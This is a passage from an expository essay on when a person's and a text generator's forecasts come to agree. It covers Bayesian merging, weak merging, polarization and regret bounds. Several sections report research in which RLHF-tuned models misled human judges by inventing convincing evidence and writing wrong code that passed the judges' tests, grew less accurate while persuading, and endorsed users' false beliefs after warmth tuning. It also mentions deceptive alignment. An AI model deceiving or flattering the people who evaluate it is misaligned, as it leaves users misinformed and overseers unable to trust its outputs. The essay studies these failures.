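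Johnston concludes that engineers should make the generator as good as possible, without worrying whether it resembles a brain. He makes an exception for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well to pass its training and then pursues other aims. With such a system, more data and a larger network could suddenly make things much worse. The Dirichlet prior doesn't protect against this, because it assumes that future texts will have the same frequencies as those already checked.

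### Tuning a generator to seem right

That assumption can also fail when engineers tune a generator to produce text that seems right, because samples checked before the tuning may no longer represent its output.

Suppose, as an ideal case, that the engineers forbid all text that seems wrong to the reader and otherwise keep the generator as close as possible to its original distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best way to do this is to drop the texts that seem wrong and rescale the probabilities of the rest. For the generator that writes 10% true text, this leaves 990 true texts and 90 false ones out of every 10,000. About 92% of the tuned generator's output is therefore true, as the reader would expect from the checked samples.

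Without the requirement to stay close, the reader's error rates no longer determine the result. A false positive rate of 1% can mean that the reader has a 1% chance of approving any given false text, in which case the generator can raise its approval only by writing true text more often. But it can also mean that the reader always approves 1% of false texts and rejects the rest. A generator could then get complete approval by writing only the false texts that the reader approves.

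In 2022 Johnston suggested testing his theory by having volunteers label both ordinary and generated text. The gap between their performance on the two should shrink as generators improve. Researchers have since run a related experiment, comparing people's judgements of a model's answers before and after tuning.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 people judged a model's answers to questions about long passages, and ten students judged short programs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of tuning a model for approval. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and the judges had the passage and three minutes. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The tuning rewarded the question-answering model according to an automatic imitation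 of human judgement, either task-specific or general. It rewarded the programming model for passing two easy tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

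The last column isn't on its own evidence against Johnston, because the false positive rate would rise to 100% even in the ideal case. Ideal tuning removes every text that seems wrong to the reader, so the reader accepts all the false texts that remain. The relevant measure is the share of accepted texts that are true. Wen and colleagues report that the models' answers were hardly more often correct after the tuning. If we treat correctness as unchanged, the changes in approval and in errors imply that, per 100 answers, judges accepted about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong ones in the three set-ups. They accepted about five fewer right answers in the first set-up, one more in the second and the same number in the third. The extra approval therefore went almost entirely to wrong answers, whereas ideal tuning would have kept the share of true answers among those accepted the same.

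The judges' comments suggest how this happened. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the tuned version's inventions were more convincing and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the judges' own tests even when it was wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people much less often.

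Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of this result to flaws in the set-up. The training software cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The automatic judge was not given the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding good. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave the model and the judge the full passage, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. The new model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while accuracy in the original experiment had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. They did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows how often people would have accepted the new model's wrong answers. They also accept that tuning for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

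In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and his co-authors defend the missing passage as realistic, since people with limited time can't check a long document either. Both sides may be right about different cases. Tuning should help when the model can find the truth and the judge can recognise it, because writing true text is then an easy way to seem right. When neither is possible, tuning can only make the model more persuasive. Johnston's proposal is meant for systems far more capable than their users, where the judge is more likely to fail to recognise the truth than the model is to fail to find it.

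Evidence from persuasion is broader, though less direct. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with language models and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. In one comparison, a second model picked the most persuasive of 12 candidate replies at each turn. This moved people's opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Both effects are small, as one would expect, since picking the best of 12 can't make any reply more than 12 times as probable as before.

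Combining everything that made models more persuasive had a larger effect. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The models also made 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, so a participant heard roughly seven times as many inaccurate ones. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive. The study measured opinions, not whether people could tell which claims were false. The same is true of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which found models more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. But someone who learned how far to trust a persuasive argument by hearing humans argue has little experience with models like these.

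People's error rates can change even when nobody has tuned the text to please them. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which participants answered 27% of questions correctly on their own and 9% with advice from a model that was usually wrong. The share who admitted they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%. So the 1% in Johnston's example applies to a reader in a particular situation, and would need to be measured again in a new one.

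### When there are more than two features

Most people want text to be clear, on the right subject and perhaps suited to a given title, as well as true. Johnston mentions a far more ambitious case, the research programme Conditioning Predictive Models, which aims to find conditions under which a generator would write a plan for building a safe superintelligence.

With m yes-or-no features there are 2^m possible combinations. A uniform Dirichlet prior covers all their possible frequencies, but the reader learns them slowly when m is large. After n labelled texts, the reader's forecast is a weighted average of the observed frequencies and the initial uniform guess, with weight n/(n + 2^m) on the observed frequencies.

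| Features | Combinations | Labelled texts needed for the observations to get 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 396 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 101,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 104 million |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 106 billion |

With enough features, each combination would pick out a single text, and the reader would be back to forecasting text in full detail.

The reader can learn faster by assuming some structure. If the reader assumes that 19 of the 20 features are independent of one another once we know whether the text is true, 39 numbers describe all the frequencies, instead of more than a million. But this prior gives probability zero to the features being linked in any other way, so the reader will never learn of such a link if there is one.

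Johnston suggests that people already use this kind of structure when they read, by imagining the author. Suppose half of all authors are careful. Careful authors cite sources in 80% of their texts and write the truth in 90%, while careless authors cite sources in 10% and write the truth in 40%. For a given author, whether a text cites sources is unrelated to whether it is true. A text that cites sources then has an 89% chance of coming from a careful author and an 84% chance of being true. This inference stays sound if tuning restricts a generator to texts that cite sources and keeps their original relative proportions. If the generator instead learns to add citations to everything it would have written anyway, only 65% of its texts with citations will be true.

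Tuning for one feature can also shift another that nobody meant to change. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) trained chatbots to sound warmer, and the chatbots became up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to endorse a user's false beliefs. In follow-up experiments, they traced the loss to the warmth rather than to a side effect of further training. A user who had checked the original chatbots' accuracy would have had no reason to expect these changes from a request for warmth.

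### Why not use a classifier of truth?

Estimating how often text that seems right is true requires texts that somebody has checked for truth. Johnston points out that anyone with such texts could instead train a classifier to predict whether a text is true. The classifier might be a better target for tuning than the reader's impression, and if it were used, the reader's opinion would no longer have to agree with the generator's.

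When few statements are false, a classifier, like a reader, can be wrong about many of those it flags. *Euston* (2026) describes a language model trained to stop going along with false mathematical statements. In a collection where 1% of statements are wrong, only about 1.5% of those the model calls false would be false, compared with about half for Johnston's reader. A classifier's biases also matter when a model is tuned against it. According to a summary of earlier research in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), automatic judges trained on people's preferences favour long answers, lists and agreement with the user, and tuning a model hard enough against such a judge eventually makes the model's answers worse. A classifier trained on checked facts would avoid some of these biases, but it would make other mistakes, which a generator could learn to exploit.

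Johnston gives three reasons for still wanting the reader's own judgement to be reliable, two of which concern labelling. One is efficiency, since labels are expensive and people already know a lot about text. Another, which he calls speculative, is that people may act on a sense of what is true or beneficial but be unable to report it accurately enough to produce labels.

His remaining reason, the most persuasive, is that people make decisions based on assumptions they never spell out. Someone who asks for a text may take it for granted that it won't do them psychological harm, and so never think of penalising harm in the tuning. They would like to be able to trust their sense that harm is unlikely, but labels can't easily justify that trust. A reader who starts with a uniform prior over the rate of harm and checks n texts without finding any should still give the next text a probability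 of 1/(n + 2) of being harmful. Getting that probability below one in a million would take about a million texts, all checked for a danger the reader hasn't thought to look for. So settling for agreement about a few features works best for features a person knows how to ask about.

### From features to consequences

The would-be millionaire also wants the text to change something in the world, and agreement about features doesn't settle what it will change. Johnston traces the problem to the difference between correlation and causation. People form most of their expectations by watching what happens rather than by intervening.

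Suppose half of a bank's loan applicants are wealthy. The bank approves 90% of wealthy applicants and 30% of the others, and ignores how they write. Wealthy applicants write formal letters 80% of the time, and the others 20%. As a result, 78% of formal letters succeed. A person and a generator who have read the same letters and seen the bank's replies could agree on this figure exactly. But if an applicant who isn't wealthy asks the generator for a formal letter, the chance of success is still 30%. It would be the same if the applicant had written the identical letter without the generator, so this doesn't conflict with Johnston's assumption that a text has the same consequences whoever writes it. Reading more letters would only make both the person and the generator more certain of the 78%.

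In 2022 Johnston also described a case in which tuning for an effect in the world does little damage. A text is *decisive* if it is certain to bring about the effect. If decisive texts account for all but a share ε of the occasions on which the effect normally occurs, then tuning until it always occurs changes the probability of any feature among successful texts by at most ε. Johnston gave a bound of 2ε, but the argument supports the smaller figure. If ε is 0.02, a reader who expects 60% of successful texts to be fantasy novels will find between 58% and 62% after the tuning. For the books that argue that the sky is blue, ε is close to one, because hardly any ordinary persuasion comes from books certain to persuade everyone, and the bound then allows almost any change. Becoming rich is presumably more like persuasion, because no text that people normally write is certain to achieve it.

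## How much agreement is possible when the condition fails?

A weaker form of agreement can cover only a few features of a text, or only the near future. Full merging requires agreement about everything still to come, which is more than someone who orders an essay needs.

In 1994 Kalai and Lehrer studied a weaker requirement called weak merging. Paula's forecasts weakly merge with Quentin's if, for any fixed number k, the distance between their forecasts of the next k tokens goes to zero with Q-probability one. If this holds for k = 1, it holds for every k, because the distance over k tokens is at most the sum of the distances that Quentin expects between their next-token forecasts at each step.

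### The next toss and the whole future

With a smooth prior, the sceptic only weakly merges with the truth about the 65% coin. QuantEcon shows that the sceptic's forecast of the next toss approaches 0.65, but the forecast of the whole future stays at a distance of one from the truth. If the prior had put even a tiny weight on exactly 0.65, it would have dominated the truth, and the sceptic's forecasts would have merged with it completely.

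For horizons between these extremes, the distance depends mainly on how far ahead the forecast looks compared with how much the learner has seen. After 10,000 tosses, the average distances from the truth are roughly as follows:

| Tosses ahead | Average distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.85 |
| All | 1 |

A user of a text generator needs agreement over a whole document. A document is finite, so weak merging eventually covers it, but longer documents require more tokens of training. In well-behaved families of sources with D unknown numbers, a learner who has seen n tokens can expect an extra loss of about (D/2) × ln(1 + h/n) nats over the next h tokens. With one unknown number, Pinsker's inequality implies that 2.5 million tokens are enough to bring the average total variation distance for a 1,000-token document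 down to 0.01. With a million unknown numbers, the same guarantee takes 2.5 trillion tokens.

Many users also care about more than one document. Suppose a generator writes a dangerous document once in a million times, and its user expects it to do so once in ten million. Their probabilities for the next document are almost identical, but the user would put the chance of at least one dangerous document in the next million at 10%, when it is actually 63%. A company deciding whether to release a model has to consider the risk over many documents.

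Weak merging also relies on continued learning, which stops when a model is released. Hutter describes someone who trains a predictor and sells it to a buyer who uses it without further learning, and he observes that agreement about the whole future would cover this case. Weak merging does not cover it. If the sceptic stopped learning after 10,000 tosses, the typical error of 0.004 would remain in every later forecast.

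### What approximate agreement is worth

In 2023 Johnston left open when approximate agreement limits what someone can lose by relying on it. The answer is elementary for a payoff that depends on the text and always lies between zero and one. If the total variation distance between two forecasts of the text is d, the expected payoffs under them differ by at most d.

The expected payoff equals the average, over all thresholds t between zero and one, of the probability that the payoff exceeds t. Each of these is the probability of an event, so it differs by at most d between the two forecasts, and so does the expected payoff. If a user compares several requests and the distance is at most d for each, the request that looks best to the user is at most 2d worse than the truly best one.

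This guarantee is useful when the stakes are modest. At a distance of 0.01, choosing by one's own forecasts lowers the expected payoff by at most 0.02. But the bound grows in proportion to the range of payoffs. If the worst loss is a million times the size of an ordinary gain, a distance of 0.01 allows an error of about 10,000 ordinary gains. Selection also weakens the bound. If a request selects a share a of texts under both distributions, and each distribution keeps its original proportions among them, the distance between the resulting distributions can be as large as d/a. If one text in a hundred satisfies the request, guaranteeing an error below 0.05 requires a distance below 0.0005 before selection.

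Weak merging can be enough for payoffs that arrive over time if later payoffs count for less. Suppose each token brings a reward between zero and one, and each reward counts 0.1% less than the one before. The rewards after the first 6,905 tokens then carry a thousandth of the total weight. If d is the distance between the two distributions over those 6,905 tokens, their expected weighted average rewards differ by at most d + 0.001, however much the distributions differ on later tokens.

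Hutter uses the same bound to show that a learner's estimate of the future reward from one fixed way of acting becomes accurate. He warns that always following the course with the highest estimated reward is often a bad idea, because it doesn't explore enough to correct the estimates for the alternatives. This warning also applies to choosing what to ask a generator for.

The bound also doesn't cover errors about a text's effects. The bank's applicant could predict every letter perfectly and still overestimate what a formal letter would achieve.

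### Agreement at almost every step

Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996), relax weak merging further. Under *almost weak merging*, the learners' forecasts of the near future must become close except at times whose share goes to zero. If Paula and Quentin differed by 0.3 only at tokens 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, they would almost weakly merge but not weakly merge, since the first ten trillion tokens contain only 14 of these positions.

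This kind of agreement is possible without domination. Lehrer and Smorodinsky show that it is enough for Paula's prior to be diffused around Quentin's, which roughly means that it gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of his prior, however small, even if it gives no weight to his prior itself.

A short calculation shows why this helps. Suppose Paula gives weight w to learners whose forecast of each token always stays within ε nats of Quentin's. Over n tokens, Quentin expects her to lose at most

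nε + ln(1/w)

nats more than he does. Per token, that is ε plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. If she gives some positive weight to such learners for every ε, however small, her average extra loss goes to zero. By Pinsker's inequality, gaps of any fixed size must then become rare.

The sceptic's prior is spread around the 65% coin in this way. It gives a weight of about one in 10,000 to biases between 0.64 and 0.66, all within about 0.0002 nats per toss of the truth, and smaller weights to narrower bands.

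For a network and a person, this condition is far easier to satisfy than domination. If the network's prior misses the person but covers learners within 0.0002 nats per token of them, the calculation still limits the typical long-run gap to about 0.01. By contrast, a lasting difference of one percentage point makes two priors singular, so neither dominates the other. The network must be able to represent the nearby learners, and its learning rule must also find them, as Bayesian updating would.

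The rate at which models improve also fits almost weak merging better than it fits dominance. If a model's excess loss keeps shrinking like 1/D^0.28, where D is the number of training tokens, the total excess is infinite, which was a reason to doubt that the model's prior dominates the source of human text. But the average excess goes to zero, as it should if the model almost weakly merges with that source. After ten trillion tokens, the excess is about 0.09 nats, which still allows a typical gap of up to 0.21 between the model's next-token distribution and the source's.

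If a person's forecasts also approached the source's, the person and the model would agree with each other. The evidence on memory makes it unlikely that a person's forecasts would do so in full detail. If repeated passages make up a steady share of what someone reads, and the reader never learns to predict them as well as the model does, even almost weak merging fails. It could still hold despite this difference only if such passages became ever rarer. It could also hold despite a lasting disagreement about the word after "the antidote is" if that phrase kept getting rarer, so a small share of exceptions isn't always harmless.

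### Learners who merge on some streams and not on others

When Paula's prior does not dominate Quentin's, they may still merge about the whole future on some of the streams he considers possible. Hutter proves that this depends on the ratio P(x₁, …, xₙ)/Q(x₁, …, xₙ) of the probabilities they gave to the text so far. With Q-probability one, the ratio converges to a finite number. The two learners merge on the streams where that number is above zero, except on a set of Q-probability zero. The proof considers a version of Quentin who has been told that the limit is above zero on his stream. Paula's prior dominates this version's prior, so the merging theorem applies.

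The logarithm of the ratio is Quentin's total loss minus Paula's. Hutter's condition therefore holds when Paula's total loss stops growing relative to Quentin's. This condition is easier to apply to a single stream than one on all events, but no finite record can show that this relative growth has stopped for good.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, settle what happens on the remaining streams. They use a theorem of Lebesgue's, by which any prior Q can be split as

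Q = δQₐ + (1 − δ)Qₛ

Here P dominates Qₐ, P and Qₛ are singular, and δ is a number between zero and one. Under the *Consensus-or-Polarization Law*, Quentin must give probability δ to merging with Paula and probability 1 − δ to the distance between their forecasts going to one. He must give probability zero to the distance settling at a value such as 0.6 or swinging back and forth forever.

The law has four premises besides Bayesian updating and countable additivity:

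- *Shared evidence.* Paula gives positive probability to every finite text that Quentin considers possible, which is local domination.
- *Increasing evidence.* Each stage adds to what the learners already know.
- *Complete evidence.* The stream eventually settles every event about which they have beliefs.
- *Regular conditional probabilities.* After each stage, their updated forecasts are proper probability distributions. This is automatic for tokens from a finite vocabulary.

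The earlier pair, who agree after a first *yes* but stay one percentage point apart after a first *no*, have a δ of one half. Quentin gives equal probability to full agreement and to a distance of one. The premise of complete evidence is a problem for Johnston's would-be millionaire, who also has beliefs about events outside the text. Two learners could read the same endless stream of text and never settle whether the plan it describes would have worked.

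Polarization in this sense can be milder than the word suggests. The sceptic and someone who knows the coin's bias are polarized, although their forecasts of the next toss converge. So are the two writers who always differ by one percentage point. The law rules out partial agreement only for forecasts of the whole future, and a user who needs a good forecast of the next document may be well served whether those forecasts converge or polarize.

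Nielsen and Stewart also show that agreement about one question can vanish after a single observation. Suppose Paula thinks there is a 10% probability that a character in a story is guilty, and Quentin thinks there is a 90% probability. The character will toss a coin, and Paula and Quentin both consider the toss fair and independent of whether the character is guilty. Both give a probability of 50% to the claim that the coin lands heads if the character is guilty and tails otherwise. After heads, Paula gives the claim 10% and Quentin gives it 90%. After tails, Paula gives it 90% and Quentin gives it 10%. A person and a generator could also agree exactly about how often texts are true, but disagree sharply once they learn one more thing about a text.

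### Agreeing about which streams are random

All of these results exclude a set of streams with total probability zero, but they do not specify which streams are in it. Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* (2022), considers only computable learners and approaches the question through the streams each learner would regard as typical.

For a learner who expects fair coin tosses, a typical stream has half heads in the long run and obeys the other statistical laws that hold with probability one. No stream can obey every such law, because each stream breaks the law "the stream is not this one", which also holds with probability one. The theory of algorithmic randomness therefore keeps only the laws that a program can help to test. In Per Martin-Löf's definition, the best known, a test is a computable series of ever-narrower sets of streams, where the learner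 gives the nth set a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. A stream is random for the learner if every test has at least one set that excludes it.

There are only countably many tests, so the random streams together have probability one. Which streams count as random depends on the learner. A typical stream from the 65% coin is random for someone who knows the bias, but not for the sceptic, who gave probability zero to that exact share of heads.

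Zaffora Blando shows that if every stream that is random for Quentin is also random for Paula, then her prior dominates his and they merge. This holds for Martin-Löf's definition of randomness and several others. Domination can be read more intuitively as agreement about which broad regularities the text will obey, even if the learners disagree about every particular forecast.

Under most definitions of randomness, though, the new condition is no easier to meet than domination. Under Martin-Löf's definition and three related ones, it is strictly stronger, so some learners merge without satisfying it. Under another family of definitions, it is equivalent to domination. Only weak 1-randomness, the loosest definition Zaffora Blando considers, gives a weaker condition. Agreement in this sense does not ensure full merging, which is not very surprising, because the share of heads in a weakly 1-random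 stream need not settle down. She left open whether it ensures weak merging.

Huttegger and colleagues identify streams on which next-token forecasts are sure to converge. They consider every computable learner Paula for whom Quentin expects a finite total extra loss. A stream is Martin-Löf random for Quentin exactly when the divergences between his next-token forecasts and each such Paula's have a finite sum along it. This replaces "with probability one" with a definite set of streams. But although they ask only for agreement about the next token, every condition they use on priors implies domination, so their result doesn't extend weak merging to more learners.

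### Doing well without covering the truth

A learner whose prior leaves out the truth can make badly wrong forecasts. In a case from QuantEcon, an agent believes that one of two sources produces all the data, but each item comes from a mixture of the two. The agent ends up believing in whichever source is closer to the mixture in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its forecasts stay wrong. For example, if a learner thinks a text contains either 20% or 80% *yes* and the true figure is 55%, the learner will become nearly certain of 80%.

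*Regret bounds* still hold when the condition fails. Regret is a predictor's total loss minus that of the best predictor in some class, on the same text. As with the universal mixture, any mixture that gives a predictor weight w has a total loss at most ln(1/w) above that predictor's, on any text, whatever its source. The learner above, starting with equal weights, loses at most 0.69 nats more over the whole text than someone who always forecasts 80%. With a thousand predictors of equal weight, the limit is 6.9 nats.

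This guarantees only performance close to that of the best predictor in the class, which may itself be poor. It doesn't guarantee agreement with Quentin, even if the class includes a model of him. If the text is an endless series of *yes* and Quentin always gives *yes* a probability of one half, a mixture that learns the pattern ends up 0.5 away from his forecast. Predictors with equal losses can also disagree. On a text that is half *yes*, someone who always forecasts 40% does exactly as well as someone who always forecasts 60%.

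In *infra-Bayesianism*, which the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis is a set of distributions rather than a single distribution. An agent judges each plan by its expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set. For example, a hypothesis might say that every second word is *yes* and leave the other words open. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn this pattern and bet on it without forecasting the other words, which an ordinary prior would have to do.

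The agent still needs the truth to lie in one of its sets. But a set can contain distributions far too complicated to list, so this is much easier to arrange than putting the truth on a list. When the agent can learn which set applies, its average payoff approaches what the best plan could guarantee against the worst member of that set. This guarantee again covers the payoff and not agreement with a person. In the example, the set allows any probability from zero to one for the open words, so there is no single forecast that could merge with Quentin's.

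A cautious user could apply the same idea to Johnston's problem. If they trust their forecast of a generator's text only to within a distance d, they can consider every distribution within that distance and plan for the worst. By the bound on payoffs, the worst-case payoff is at most d below the payoff they would expect from their forecast. They would still have to find out how large d is for this generator, and neither regret bounds nor infra-Bayesianism provides a way to do that.
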